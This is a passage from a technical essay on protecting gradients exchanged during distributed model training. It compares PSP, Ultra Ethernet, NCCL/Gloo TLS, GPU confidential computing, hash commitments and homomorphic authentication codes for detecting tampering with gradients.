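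Ultra Ethernet offers a delivery mode for idempotent operations, which have the same result whether the receiver performs them once or twice. The transport does not protect this mode against replay. Writing a block of data to a fixed address is normally idempotent, but it may not be safe to use this mode for gradients. Suppose worker 1 writes a partial sum into worker 2's buffer in iteration 100, and the workers reuse that buffer in iteration 101. An attacker who replays the first write at the right moment overwrites the current numbers with those from iteration 100, and the tag verifies as long as the key is still in use. The consortium suggests adding a nonce in the application, changing keys to shorten the period of risk, or turning the mode off.

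### Which parts of a packet the tags cover

PSP and Ultra Ethernet both let operators leave some headers readable while authenticating them. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh call this critical for Google, because monitoring tools can attribute traffic to applications without a key.

| Part of the packet | PSP | Ultra Ethernet |
|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | not authenticated | authenticated |
| Congestion and priority marks | not authenticated | not authenticated |
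| Outer UDP header, if present | ordinary checksum only | depends on settings |
| Security header | authenticated | authenticated |
| Transport headers | authenticated, encryption optional | authenticated, encryption optional |
| Gradient data | authenticated, normally encrypted | authenticated and encrypted |

PSP loses little security by leaving the IP addresses unauthenticated, because if an attacker redirects a packet to another card, that card has a different device key and rejects it. In an Ultra Ethernet domain, every card could derive the key for a misdirected packet, so the receiver needs an authenticated address to confirm that the packet was meant for it.

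Both protocols authenticate each packet separately. A card that splits a 512 KiB piece of a gradient into 4 KiB packets makes 128 authentication tags. The receiver can check each packet as it arrives, so packets can take different paths through the network and arrive in any order.

Switches have to change the congestion marks to signal senders to slow down. The sending card can't predict those changes, and the switches have no key to authenticate them. Ultra Ethernet also lets an overloaded switch trim a packet, cutting off the data and forwarding only the start, so that the receiver can request the packet again. Trimming removes the tag, so the receiver can't verify what is left, although it may be able to decrypt it.

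The Ultra Ethernet Consortium limits the damage by restricting how a card may use this information. A trimmed packet can affect congestion control and retransmission, but it must not open a connection or cause the card to write data to memory. A compromised switch can therefore slow the job with false marks or needless trimming, but can't use them to put false values into a gradient.

Each card also counts the packets in a domain that fail authentication. Once the count passes a threshold, the card drops every packet in that domain and alerts the management service. This limits how many guesses a forger can make, but it also gives an attacker a more drastic way to stop a job. A switch that damages enough packets can cut a card off from the rest of its job until the operator changes the key.

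As with MACsec's "check" setting, the presence of the protocol doesn't guarantee protection. An Ultra Ethernet card has to support protected and unprotected services at the same time. If a packet arrives without a security header, the security sublayer marks it as unauthenticated and passes it to the layer above, which has to reject it if it is addressed to a protected service. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the cryptography by leaving out the header.

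Distance may also affect the choice. Google uses PSP both inside and between its data centres. Ultra Ethernet packets can cross any IP network, but Hoefler and colleagues designed the first version mainly for links of 10 to 150 metres. Its security would work the same way over the 83-kilometre fibre mentioned earlier, but they did not design its transport for such distances.

### Why a group key proves membership but not origin

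Cluster mode gives every sender its own packet key, but the key does not prove which member sent a packet. It is derived only from the domain key, which every member has, and values that are not secret. For example, one of the standard's published test cases derives the key for a card with the address 192.168.42.1. Any card in the domain can put that address into the same formula and get the same key, and must do so to verify that card's packets.

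In the three-worker ring, worker 2 expects a0+a1 from worker 1. An attacker who controls worker 0's card can derive worker 1's packet key, write worker 1's identifier into the header and compute a valid tag over any numbers. The attacker must also supply a plausible sequence number and memory address. An accomplice at a switch could copy worker 1's packets to worker 0, where the attacker can decrypt them with the domain key and read both values.

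*Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (Cena, Seno and Scanzio, 2025) describes the same weakness in cars, where several devices may share one MACsec key. A multimedia system infected through a malicious download could impersonate the wheel-speed sensors and send false readings to the anti-lock brakes.

Their remedy adds a chain of one-time keys. The sender applies a one-way function H repeatedly to a random number and uses the results as keys in reverse order, so each key is H of the next. It gives the receivers the last value computed, K₀, over a secure channel, then includes K₁ in its first message, K₂ in its second, and so on. Receivers check that H(K₁) = K₀ and that H(K₂) = K₁. Other members of the group can verify each key when it appears, but they can't work out the next one.

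This adds little overhead, but it suits a training network poorly. Cena and colleagues acknowledge that a device on the path can hold back a message, take the key from it and attach that key to a forgery. They set this attack aside because many devices in a car share a single cable, on which nobody can hold a message back. In a training cluster, a compromised switch or gateway can hold messages back, and end-to-end authentication is meant to defeat this attacker. The older TESLA protocol, on which their method is based, resists the attack by releasing each key only after the message it protects, but receivers would then have to hold each gradient until its key arrived.

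### Do workers in one job need protection from each other?

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium states that a secure domain provides no isolation between the processes of a job. A good argument for this is that all the workers usually run the same program for the same owner, and a malicious worker can do plenty of harm without impersonating another. In the earlier example, the three workers contributed 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, for a total of 0.6. If worker 0 wants the total to be 0.4, it doesn't have to forge a message from worker 1. It can report 0 instead of 0.2. Origin authentication would not detect this, because the false number does come from worker 0.

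The argument is weaker when the operator tries to identify the compromised machine. If worker 0 has forged messages from worker 1, the records at worker 2's card identify the wrong machine. The operator may then replace a healthy server and leave the compromised one in the job. The assumption of a single owner also fails if several organisations train a model together.

A stolen key is the more serious problem. An attacker who extracts the domain key from one card and also controls a gateway can decrypt, alter and re-tag traffic between any two workers whose packets pass through that gateway, without controlling either worker. In a job with 10,000 cards, the end-to-end protection of every connection depends on the least secure card. With PSP, an attacker who takes over one card and its host gets only the keys for that machine's own connections, and a gateway still can't alter traffic between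 other machines.

Operators could possibly reduce this risk within Ultra Ethernet by using smaller domains. In a ring, each card communicates with only two neighbours. If every neighbouring pair had its own domain, each card would hold two keys, and a valid tag would identify the sender. A ring of 1,000 cards would need 1,000 domains. The standard's examples don't include this arrangement. It also works less well when every worker sends data to every other, because each card would then need 999 keys, bringing back much of the key storage that secure domains were designed to avoid.

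## Authentication between training processes

Tags made by network cards leave the server's bus and memory unprotected, and they don't show which iteration or bucket the numbers belong to. The training processes can solve both problems by authenticating the messages themselves. In the two-site example, worker 1's process would compute a message authentication code over the partial sum a0+a1, and worker 2's process would verify it with a key that only these two processes hold. The network cards, switches and gateways would carry the tag as ordinary data.

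The code for this would have to go into the communication library, because a training program gives the library a whole bucket and gets back the finished sum, so it never handles a partial sum. Even then, worker 1's tag would show only that a0+a1 came from worker 1, not whether a0 was genuine.

### What the tag has to cover

If the tag covered only the numbers, an attacker could still deliver genuine numbers at the wrong time or in the wrong place. The sender therefore has to include labels in the authenticated data. A message format for the ring all-reduce would need these ten:

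| Label | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|
| Job | insert gradients from another job that uses the same key |
| Membership epoch | replay messages from before a restart |
| Iteration | replay a chunk from an earlier iteration |
| Bucket | swap the gradients of two groups of layers |
| Phase | deliver a partial sum in place of a finished sum |
| Chunk | swap two chunks of the same bucket |
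| Sender | pass off one worker's message as another's |
| Receiver | divert a message to another worker, or return it to its sender |
| Data type | make the receiver read the same bytes as different numbers |
| Length | drop the end of a chunk that travels in several tagged pieces |

The membership epoch is a number that the job increases whenever it restarts or its set of workers changes. Suppose a job fails at iteration 1,000 and restarts from a checkpoint saved at iteration 900. It repeats 100 iterations, so messages recorded the first time would have the right iteration numbers if replayed. The old gradients may be wrong for the new run, for example because the developers restarted it to skip bad data. The restart may also reset message counters to zero, so the workers need new keys or nonces that include the epoch.

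The phase is necessary because worker 0 sends chunk a to worker 1 twice in every iteration. In the earlier example, it first sends its own share, 0.2, and later forwards the finished sum, 0.6. Without the phase, an attacker could replay the first message in place of the second, leaving worker 1 with 0.2 while the other two workers have 0.6, and their copies of the model would diverge.

If a message states its data type in an unauthenticated field, an attacker could change that field and make the receiver misread the values. For example, the 16 bits that represent 1.0 in bfloat16, a number format common in training, represent 1.875 in half precision. Authenticating the length is partly redundant, since AES-GCM already detects a change in the length of a single tagged message. But if a chunk travels in several pieces, each with its own tag, the receiver needs the total length to notice that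 the last piece is missing and a number on each piece to put them in order.

Each label should have a fixed width. If the software just joined the digits, the labels for bucket 1, chunk 23 and for bucket 12, chunk 3 would both become 123, and a tag for one would be valid for the other. All ten labels fit in about 50 bytes, and the sender can pass them to AES-GCM as the header, which the cipher authenticates but does not encrypt.

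The labels that identify a message don't have to cross the network. The receiving worker already has a record of which message should come next, so it can build the labels itself and use them to compute the tag. A replayed or swapped message then fails the tag check, just as an altered one does. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a similar defence in NVIDIA's accelerators. The receiver ignores the nonce that arrives with a message and uses its own message count, which will have increased by the time a message is replayed. A simple count works only if messages arrive in order. When several buckets are in transit at once, each needs its own count or explicit labels.

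### Verifying before or after the addition

Worker 2 can verify a0+a1 before adding a2, or it can add first and verify later. If it verifies first, it can discard a message that fails and ask for it again, so a false number never enters a sum. The accelerators in Lee and colleagues' design work in this order. But worker 2 then has to store the incoming data and can't begin the addition until the tag arrives.

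Adding gradients before verifying them avoids this delay, but the workers must finish verifying before the optimizer step, which uses the summed gradients to update the model's parameters. Damage from a false gradient is hard to undo after that step. Common optimizers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients, so one false gradient also affects later updates.

Late verification is more complicated in a ring because workers pass on sums before checking them. Suppose an attacker changes worker 1's partial sum from 0.1 to −0.1. Worker 2 adds 0.5 and sends 0.4 to worker 0 with a valid tag, and worker 0 forwards it to worker 1, again with a valid tag. Worker 2 finds the error when it checks the tag on −0.1, but the other two workers can't, because every message they received had a valid tag. Each worker therefore has to wait for an authenticated confirmation from all the others before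 it updates the model. An alarm sent only after a failure would not be enough, because the attacker could block it.

If a check fails, the workers have to discard the sum and either repeat the all-reduce or skip the iteration. They can't reliably subtract the false number, because floating-point addition rounds its results. If the attacker sent infinity, subtracting it would not give a number. To repeat the all-reduce, each worker needs its original gradients. An all-reduce often overwrites them with its result, so the workers would need memory for a second copy.

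Adding gradients before verifying them also conflicts with the normal use of AES-GCM, which releases decrypted data only after the tag is verified. Workers that don't need secrecy could use GMAC, which authenticates gradients without encrypting them. For most jobs, verifying first seems safer if the tagged units are small enough to keep the delay short.

### When a network card can overwrite a checked buffer

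A compromised network card can corrupt the sum even if worker 2 verifies the tag before adding, as long as the card can still write to the buffer through RDMA. It could write the genuine 0.1, wait for the verification to succeed, and then replace the value with −0.1 before the accelerator reads it for the addition.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. In ordinary RDMA, an attacker in the network who has seen the buffer's address and access key may be able to exploit it without compromising the network card, by forging a write that the card carries out.

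The remedy is to check a copy that the card can't write:

1. The card writes the message into a receive buffer.
2. The receiver copies the message into private memory.
3. The receiver verifies the tag over the copy.
4. If the tag is valid, the accelerator adds the numbers from the copy and stores the result in private memory too.

The receiver has to copy the buffer before verifying it, because otherwise the card could change the data between the check and the copy. The finished sum needs the same protection until the optimizer has used it.

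Private memory needs protection that doesn't depend on the network card. RDMA access keys don't provide this, because the card itself enforces them. For ordinary server memory, the operating system can use the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which addresses a device can reach. When the card writes directly to an accelerator on the same bus switch, the traffic may bypass the IOMMU. In that case, the accelerator has to limit how much of its memory it exposes on the bus.

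Decryption can provide the copy without extra work, since it reads encrypted data from one place and writes the numbers to another. The software must read each block only once and use that reading for both the tag check and the decryption. If it verified the tag in one pass and decrypted from the same buffer in a second, the card could change the data in between.

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode follows this pattern for traffic between the CPU and the accelerator. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, encrypted data sits in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that other devices and software can access. The accelerator brings the data into its protected memory, decrypts it and verifies the tag before processing it.

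### One tag per packet, chunk or bucket

Larger tagged units need fewer tags but give a forger slightly better odds. Suppose a worker sends an entire 400 MB bucket, or 100 million 32-bit numbers, under one AES-GCM tag. The bucket contains 25 million blocks of 16 bytes. With the earlier formula, n/2ᵗ, and a 128-bit tag, the odds of a successful forgery are

25,000,000 / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 2⁻¹⁰³

per attempt, or about 1 in 10³¹. An attacker who made a million attempts a second for a century would still have a chance of only about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁵. This assumes that the key stays secret and no nonce repeats.

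The table compares the options for this bucket in a ring of eight workers, which split it into 50 MB chunks. It also includes the 512 KiB pieces that NCCL uses to move large messages.

| One tag per | Size | Tags for 400 MB | Size of all tags | Forgery odds per attempt | Time to receive at 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet | 4 KiB | 97,657 | 1.6 MB | 2⁻¹²⁰ | 0.08 microseconds |
| Piece | 512 KiB | 763 | 12 KB | 2⁻¹¹³ | 10 microseconds |
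| Chunk | 50 MB | 8 | 128 bytes | 2⁻¹⁰⁶ | 1 millisecond |
| Bucket | 400 MB | 1 | 16 bytes | 2⁻¹⁰³ | 8 milliseconds |

Smaller units don't make the whole bucket safer. An attacker who tries to forge each of the 97,657 packets once has a chance of about 97,657 × 2⁻¹²⁰ of succeeding at least once, which is again 2⁻¹⁰³. All of these odds are negligible, so the choice of unit size depends on delay, memory and the overhead of a failed check.

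A tag on each packet lets the receiver reject bad data almost immediately and request only 4 KiB again. This suits a network card, which already handles individual packets. A training process receives only the assembled data, and it would have to track nearly 100,000 checks per bucket to use per-packet tags.

Workers cannot use a single tag for everything they send in the reduce-scatter phase if they must verify data before adding it. In a three-worker ring, worker 0 has to receive c2 from worker 2 before it can send c2+c0 and complete its message. To verify c2 first, worker 0 would have to wait for worker 2's tag, while worker 2 waited for worker 1's and worker 1 waited for worker 0's, so the all-reduce would never finish. A tag per bucket works when one worker sends a complete bucket to another, or when the workers add first and verify later.

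One tag per chunk avoids the deadlock, but each worker must store 50 MB before it can start adding. Tagging each 512 KiB piece looks like a better compromise for a ring. The receiver can add one piece while the next is arriving, and the tags make up only about 0.003% of the traffic.

Smaller units also give an accelerator more work to do in parallel. A long message can still be processed in parallel, because the accelerator can compute the terms of the polynomial given earlier separately and combine them at the end, though this makes the software more complicated. Lee and colleagues describe the tag calculation as inherently sequential, but that applies only to the usual procedure, in which each multiplication uses the result of the one before.

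### What NCCL, Gloo and PyTorch provide

The common training libraries don't offer a tag of this kind for RDMA traffic. Their developers largely leave security to the operator's network.

By default, NCCL does not encrypt network traffic. According to NVIDIA's *Setup*, users are responsible for running it over a secure network, both for the initial connections between processes and for high-speed data exchange. Users can build NCCL with TLS support, in which case every process receives the same secret key of at least 32 bytes before it opens any connections. NCCL uses this key to authenticate each TLS 1.3 handshake and to derive new keys for its traffic. If the user has configured encryption but NCCL can't load a suitable TLS library, it reports an error instead of falling back to unprotected traffic.

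This option covers only TCP connections that NCCL manages itself. NVIDIA lists RDMA, NVLink (its direct connection between accelerators), shared memory and independent network plugins among the routes that remain unencrypted. On a typical large cluster, TLS would therefore protect the job's setup messages but not the gradients. An operator could send the gradients over TCP too, but they would then have to pass through the CPU. All workers in a job share one key, so one worker could pose as another when it opens a connection.

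NCCL also has a setting for a 64-bit "magic" value, which AMD's *Environment Variables* says processes exchange when they open certain TCP connections. The value can help keep separate jobs apart, but it doesn't authenticate the processes, because anyone who reads it on an unencrypted connection can repeat it.

Gloo is another communication library, which PyTorch users mainly use for data in CPU memory. Its processes first find one another in a step called rendezvous and then open connections, in some cases between every pair of machines, according to Gloo's documentation. The PyTorch 2.6 source file *GlooDeviceFactory.cpp* shows that a user can select TLS for these connections by setting environment variables that give the locations of a private key, a certificate and the certificates of trusted authorities. This works only if the developer compiled TLS support into the program. On Linux,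 Gloo uses plain TCP by default.

Separate private keys could give each Gloo worker its own identity, which NCCL's shared key can't do. But Gloo's settings don't include a list of which certificate belongs to which rank. If Gloo accepts any certificate from a trusted authority, a worker with a valid certificate could still impersonate another worker. To rule this out, an operator would have to check how Gloo matches certificates to workers.

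| Traffic | Protection in the library | Key |
|---|---|---|
| NCCL over TCP | TLS 1.3, off by default | one shared key for the job |
| NCCL over RDMA or NVLink | none | – |
| Gloo over TCP | TLS, if compiled in and selected | private key and certificate |
| PyTorch's own coordination messages | none | – |

TLS splits a stream into records of up to 16 KiB and authenticates each one. It also numbers them, so an attacker can't replay or reorder records within a connection. This gives much of the same protection as the iteration, bucket and chunk labels, as long as the software at both ends agrees on what each part of the stream contains.

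The last row of the table may describe the most serious problem. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, also from version 2.6, warns that the distributed features are for internal communication only. They have no authorization protocol, accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checks. Anyone who can reach a job over the network can therefore run arbitrary code with the user's privileges. The policy does not treat this as a vulnerability in PyTorch.

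An attacker with access to the coordination channels between training processes can take over a worker and have its software compute valid tags for false gradients, without needing to forge a message. Authenticating gradients is therefore of little use unless the operator also restricts access to these channels, for example with a private network, a firewall or authenticated tunnels.

Tags also do not protect against every software error. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* lists a fix for a bug that corrupted data when a program divided one block of memory in a particular way. If such a bug damages the numbers before the sender computes the tag or after the receiver checks it, the tag still verifies. The end-to-end argument therefore applies inside the training process too.

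### Moving the endpoint into the accelerator

A tag made by the training process does not protect against the host's operating system, which can normally read the process's memory and take its keys. A compromised hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can do the same. Confidential computing addresses this weakness by limiting trust to the processor and accelerator packages. In NVIDIA's version, the CPU protects a virtual machine from the rest of the host, and the accelerator protects its own memory, so a hostile host or network card handles only encrypted and tagged data.

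When the virtual machine starts, its accelerator driver and the accelerator's firmware agree on a secret key through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which works even if others can read the connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that programs may run only after the accelerator passes attestation. The hardware then protects transfers with AES-GCM and keeps the keys where the hypervisor can't reach them. The AES-GCM tag is a message authentication code because both ends hold the same key, though they call it a digital signature. Their threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service, so a hostile host can still disconnect the network or the power.

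The driver has to be inside the protected virtual machine because it sends the accelerator its commands. An attacker who controlled the driver could leave every encrypted message intact and still make the accelerator add the wrong buffer.

*Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype, based on a Graphcore accelerator, that doesn't need a CPU with confidential-computing features. This is possible because Graphcore's compiler decides in advance how data will move within the chip and between the chip and the host. The accelerator loads this schedule as part of its program, and the host can't alter it once the job is running. The accelerator's own encryption engines protect its traffic with the host. However, the prototype did not encrypt the links between accelerators, so someone with physical access could tamper with gradients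 there. Vaswani and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the prototype that later chips could fix with more encryption engines.

NVIDIA's products have gradually extended protection to these links:

| Generation | CPU to accelerator | Accelerator to accelerator | Accelerators in one protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-accelerator mode | encrypted | – | 1 |
| Hopper, multi-accelerator mode | encrypted | not encrypted | 8 |
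| Blackwell | encrypted | encrypted | up to 8 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | encrypted | encrypted | 72 |

The ring that Lee and colleagues describe, in which accelerators verify each other's tags, matches Blackwell but not Hopper's multi-accelerator mode. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one participant explains that Blackwell has dedicated hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. The feature was not available at first, but another participant later confirmed that it worked on servers with eight B200 accelerators, using version 590 of NVIDIA's driver.

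Vera Rubin, the current generation, extends the protected group from one server to a rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain containing 72 accelerators, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. An all-reduce that stays in the rack can run entirely inside this domain.

A large training job needs many racks, and gradients that leave a rack need separate protection. In confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell, NVIDIA disabled direct RDMA between the accelerator and the network card, so traffic to other servers must pass through the CPU. In the two-site example, worker 1's accelerator would encrypt a0+a1 and send it to the protected virtual machine on its server. The virtual machine would verify and decrypt it, then encrypt it again for the virtual machine at the other site, for example with NCCL's TLS option. That second machine would also verify and decrypt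 it, then encrypt it for worker 2's accelerator.

The partial sum would therefore carry three tags in succession. It would never be readable on a bus, in a network card or at a gateway. The virtual machines would be the endpoints for traffic between servers and would have to handle the sum unencrypted, so an attacker who found a flaw in their software could still change it.

For Vera Rubin racks, NVIDIA also offers DOCA, its software platform for programming network cards and the processors on them. DOCA can provide end-to-end encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. Because DOCA is software for network cards, the encryption probably starts and ends at those cards. If so, the operator would have to trust them again, even though the accelerators on either side treat everything outside the rack's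 security domain as hostile.

Sina News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, a confidential computing option for developers who rent whole servers without a hypervisor. The developer operates and verifies the environment, and NVIDIA treats the infrastructure provider as untrusted. The developer has no provider hypervisor to exclude, but probably has to trust more of its own software, including the host operating system.

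## Authenticating gradients that are summed on the way

Even if every process in the ring verifies every tag, worker 2 cannot determine what worker 0 contributed. It receives only a0+a1 from worker 1, which is 0.1 in the earlier example. The two shares could be the genuine 0.2 and −0.1, or they could be 5 and −4.9. Worker 1's tag is valid in both cases because it covers the partial sum, not the shares. In a ring of 1,000 workers, the worker that completes a chunk receives the sum of the other 999 contributions with only its neighbour's tag.

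Authentication between training processes is therefore also hop-by-hop, with workers as the hops. In Lee and colleagues' design, each accelerator checks one tag and makes another, much as a gateway does. Unlike a gateway, however, a worker is supposed to change the data, and the next worker can't distinguish a correct addition from a false one.

This gives a malicious worker no extra power over the total, because the worker could misreport its own share anyway. But it prevents the other workers from examining individual shares, limiting their size or finding out afterwards who sent a bad one.

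Finished sums are easier to protect because their bytes no longer change. Worker 2 needs to sign the finished chunk a only once, and worker 1 can verify that signature even though worker 0 forwarded the chunk. Worker 0 can't change the total without worker 1 detecting it, but the signature doesn't prove that worker 2 added correctly.

### Sending every signed update to every party

The simplest way to preserve origin is to stop summing on the way. Each of n parties signs its own update and sends it to all the others, and each receiver verifies the signatures and does the addition itself. If an update has S bytes, each party receives (n−1)S bytes. In a ring all-reduce, it receives n−1 chunks of partial sums and n−1 chunks of finished sums, each of S/n bytes, for a total of 2(n−1)S/n. The ratio is

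(n−1)S ÷ [2(n−1)S/n] = n/2.

| Parties | Received in a ring | Received as signed updates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | S | S | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 S | 3 S | 2 |
| 8 | 1.75 S | 7 S | 4 |
| 64 | 1.97 S | 63 S | 32 |

A party can be a whole site. Each site first sums its own workers' gradients over its local network, then signs the total and sends it to the other sites. With two sites and a 400 MB bucket, each site receives 400 MB whether the totals are sent separately or summed on the way, so preserving the origin of each total adds no traffic. With eight sites, each receives 2.8 GB if the totals are sent separately, instead of 700 MB. Since links between sites are often the bottleneck, the extra traffic would be a serious burden.

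Gradients are still summed inside each site, so the signature identifies the site but not the worker. This is a reasonable compromise if each site has a single operator and the operators are mainly concerned about the gateways or one another.

The parties must add the updates in an agreed order, because the order affects rounding and different rounding would make their copies of the model diverge. They also need to detect a party that signs two different updates and sends each to some of the others, which they can do by comparing hashes of the updates they received. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding other data with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Two different updates with valid signatures and the same iteration and bucket labels would prove that the signer had cheated or lost control of its key.

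### Committing to hashes before the exchange

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol for groups that pool their computers to train a model but don't fully trust one another. The protocol preserves each gradient's origin until it is added to the others, with little more traffic than an ordinary all-reduce.

The protocol makes one worker responsible for each chunk. If worker 2 is responsible for chunk a, workers 0 and 1 send a0 and a1 directly to it, and it returns the result to both. Each worker receives as many bytes of gradients as in a ring, but from all the other workers instead of one neighbour. The commitment steps are:

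1. Each worker publishes a public key when it joins, and signs its messages from then on.
2. In each iteration, it divides its gradient into chunks and broadcasts a hash of each one.
3. It then sends each chunk to the responsible worker, which checks the chunk against the hash.
4. The responsible worker combines the chunks, broadcasts a hash of the result and sends the result to the others, which check it against that hash.

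Gorbunov and colleagues combine the chunks with a robust average that limits the influence of outliers, but the commitments would work equally well with a plain sum.

If a worker broadcasts a hash of its gradient and later changes the gradient, the two won't match. The last worker to add its share has an advantage. In the ring, worker 2 sees the partial sum of 0.1 before it adds a2, so it could replace a2 with a share that produces any total it wants. If it has already broadcast a hash of a2, an auditor can catch the substitution.

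Randomly chosen auditors recompute other workers' gradients from the same model and data, and compare the hashes. The draw happens after the commitments, so an attacker can't cheat only in iterations when nobody will check. If an auditor reports a mismatch, all the workers repeat the calculation and expel either the accused worker or the accuser. In an experiment with 16 workers, 7 of them malicious, the protocol usually expelled all the attackers within 150 iterations of the first attack.

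Audits are much better at stopping a long campaign of false updates than a single damaging one, and they don't prevent the first. Suppose an honest auditor checks one of 16 workers, chosen at random, in every iteration. A worker that cheats once escapes with a probability of 15/16. If it cheats in 100 iterations, the probability that it is never caught falls to (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

They also require every auditor to have access to the training data, so organisations that want to keep their data private can't use them. The recomputed gradient must match the original bit for bit, because a tiny rounding difference produces a completely different hash. An operator would need software that adds in the same order each time, and probably identical accelerators.

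Hash size doesn't depend on model size, but the number of hashes grows with the square of the number of workers. At 32 bytes each, the chunk hashes for one exchange take up 2 KB with 8 workers, 32 MB with 1,000 and 3.2 GB with 10,000. The method is therefore better suited to a few sites or organisations than to every accelerator in a large cluster.

An operator could also add commitments to an ordinary ring. Each worker would broadcast a hash of its shares before the all-reduce and sign the partial sums it sends. If an iteration later looked suspicious, an auditor could obtain a0 and a1, check them against the hashes and compare their sum with the 0.1 that worker 1 signed. The auditor could then identify the first worker that added incorrectly, but the workers would have to store their gradients or be able to reproduce them exactly.

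### Tags that add up with the gradients

With a linearly homomorphic message authentication code, a device that adds gradients can also add their tags to get a valid tag for the sum, without needing a key. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) describes such a code as an optional part of a system for encrypted all-reduce.

The workers share a secret number Z and agree on a large prime p. For each gradient value xᵢ, which must be an integer, worker i uses a fresh secret number sᵢ and computes

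tagᵢ = (sᵢ − xᵢ) / Z mod p.

The network adds up the values and, separately, the tags. The receiver knows the sum of the secret numbers and accepts the result if

(sum of values) + Z · (sum of tags) = (sum of secret numbers) mod p.

Take the earlier gradients of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, written as tenths, with Z = 7 and p = 101:

| | Value x | Secret number s | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 0 | 2 | 30 | 28/7 = 4 |
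| Worker 1 | −1 | 48 | 49/7 = 7 |
| Worker 2 | 5 | 61 | 56/7 = 8 |
| Sum | 6 | 139 | 19 |

The check succeeds because 6 + 7 · 19 = 139. If a switch changes the sum from 6 to 4, the left side becomes 137 and the check fails. To hide the change, the switch would have to adjust the tag by 2/Z, which requires knowing Z. With a 64-bit prime, a guess succeeds about once in 2⁶⁴ attempts.

Workers must never use the same secret number for two values. Subtracting the two tags would cancel that number, and an attacker who could see the values could then solve for Z. Nonce reuse has the same effect in AES-GCM.

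This code detects tampering by a device that has no key, but it doesn't prove where the gradients came from. Every worker needs Z to make its tags, so any worker can forge a valid tag for a false sum. Linearly homomorphic signatures could in principle avoid this, because only the holder of a private key can sign, while anyone can combine and verify the signatures. The basic schemes combine messages from a single signer, so gradients from many workers would need a more elaborate scheme that supports multiple signers. The combined signature would then show that the sum consists of signed gradients, without revealing the individual gradients.

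Adding a 64-bit tag to each 32-bit value also triples the traffic, and Chrapek and colleagues expect the increase could exceed 200%. Workers could reduce this traffic by multiplying the values in a chunk by secret weights, adding the products and making one tag for the result. AES-GCM compresses its blocks in a similar way, but its tags can't be combined as the gradients are summed because they are compatible with exclusive-or, not ordinary addition.

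Researchers have tried related methods in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and a server sums their updates. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) reviews several of them. The earliest used homomorphic hashes to let participants check the server's sum, which added significant overhead. A later one replaced the most computationally demanding operations with a lightweight pseudorandom generator.

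### Why rounding breaks these tags

The equations above require exact addition, and computers round floating-point sums. In bfloat16, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. As a result,

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

The combined tag would be valid for the exact total of 258. If the workers added in the first order, their untampered result of 256 would fail the check. The receiver can't accept small errors, because the tag doesn't show how far a wrong sum is from the right one. Chrapek and colleagues know of no homomorphic authentication code for floating-point numbers. Some of NCCL's newer reduction code adds numbers at 32-bit precision, which NVIDIA says improves accuracy and determinism, but 32-bit sums are also rounded.

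The usual remedy is fixed-point encoding. Each worker multiplies its gradient values by a shared scale and rounds them once to integers before making the tag. Integer addition is then exact in any order, as long as the sum doesn't overflow.

The integer range must be large enough for the sum of all workers' gradients, which leaves fewer bits for each worker's values. *Secure Summation via Subset Sums* (2019), which hides gradients from a server by splitting them into random parts, sizes its integer range this way. With 1,024 workers, the sum can be 1,024 times as large as one worker's value, so it needs 10 extra bits. A 32-bit integer then leaves 22 bits for each value, including the sign. If the operator allows values between −1 and 1, the smallest step is 2⁻²¹, or about 0.0000005, and anything smaller than half of that rounds to zero. Bfloat16, by comparison, can represent values as small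 as about 10⁻³⁸.

A separate scale for each bucket would help when some layers have much smaller gradients than others. But the workers have to agree on the scales before the exchange, and an unexpectedly large gradient would have to be clipped.

The encoding can also increase traffic. A job that normally exchanges 16-bit gradients can't easily switch to 16-bit integers, because with 1,024 workers only 6 bits would be left for each share. Using 32-bit integers doubles the traffic, and adding a 64-bit tag to every value brings it to six times the original. One tag per chunk would keep it close to double.

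### Letting a switch do the addition

Many operators already let devices other than the workers add gradients. NVIDIA offers this as SHARP, which moves collective operations such as all-reduce from the processors into the network. According to the survey *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), the switches intercept the all-reduce packets, add the numbers in their arithmetic units and return the result to the hosts. Each worker sends and receives its gradient once, compared with nearly twice that amount of data in a large ring. Chrapek and colleagues cite measurements in which such systems cut delay by a factor of 3 to 18.

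A switch must read the gradients to add them, so ordinary end-to-end encryption would prevent it from adding them. Its output also differs from anything a worker sent, so end-to-end authentication tags between network cards would fail. Existing systems send the data unprotected, according to Chrapek and colleagues, so a switch can change the result without the program detecting it. Operators could protect the cables with MACsec where the network supports it, but they would still have to trust the switch.

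SHARP uses secret keys, but not to authenticate gradients. NVIDIA's *SHARP in Public Cloud* tells administrators to set a 64-bit key, and switches ignore configuration messages that lack it. A separate key for each job stops one customer from sending management messages in another's name, and partition keys keep customers' traffic apart. These measures make it harder for one customer to disrupt another's job, but they wouldn't expose a switch that adds gradients incorrectly.

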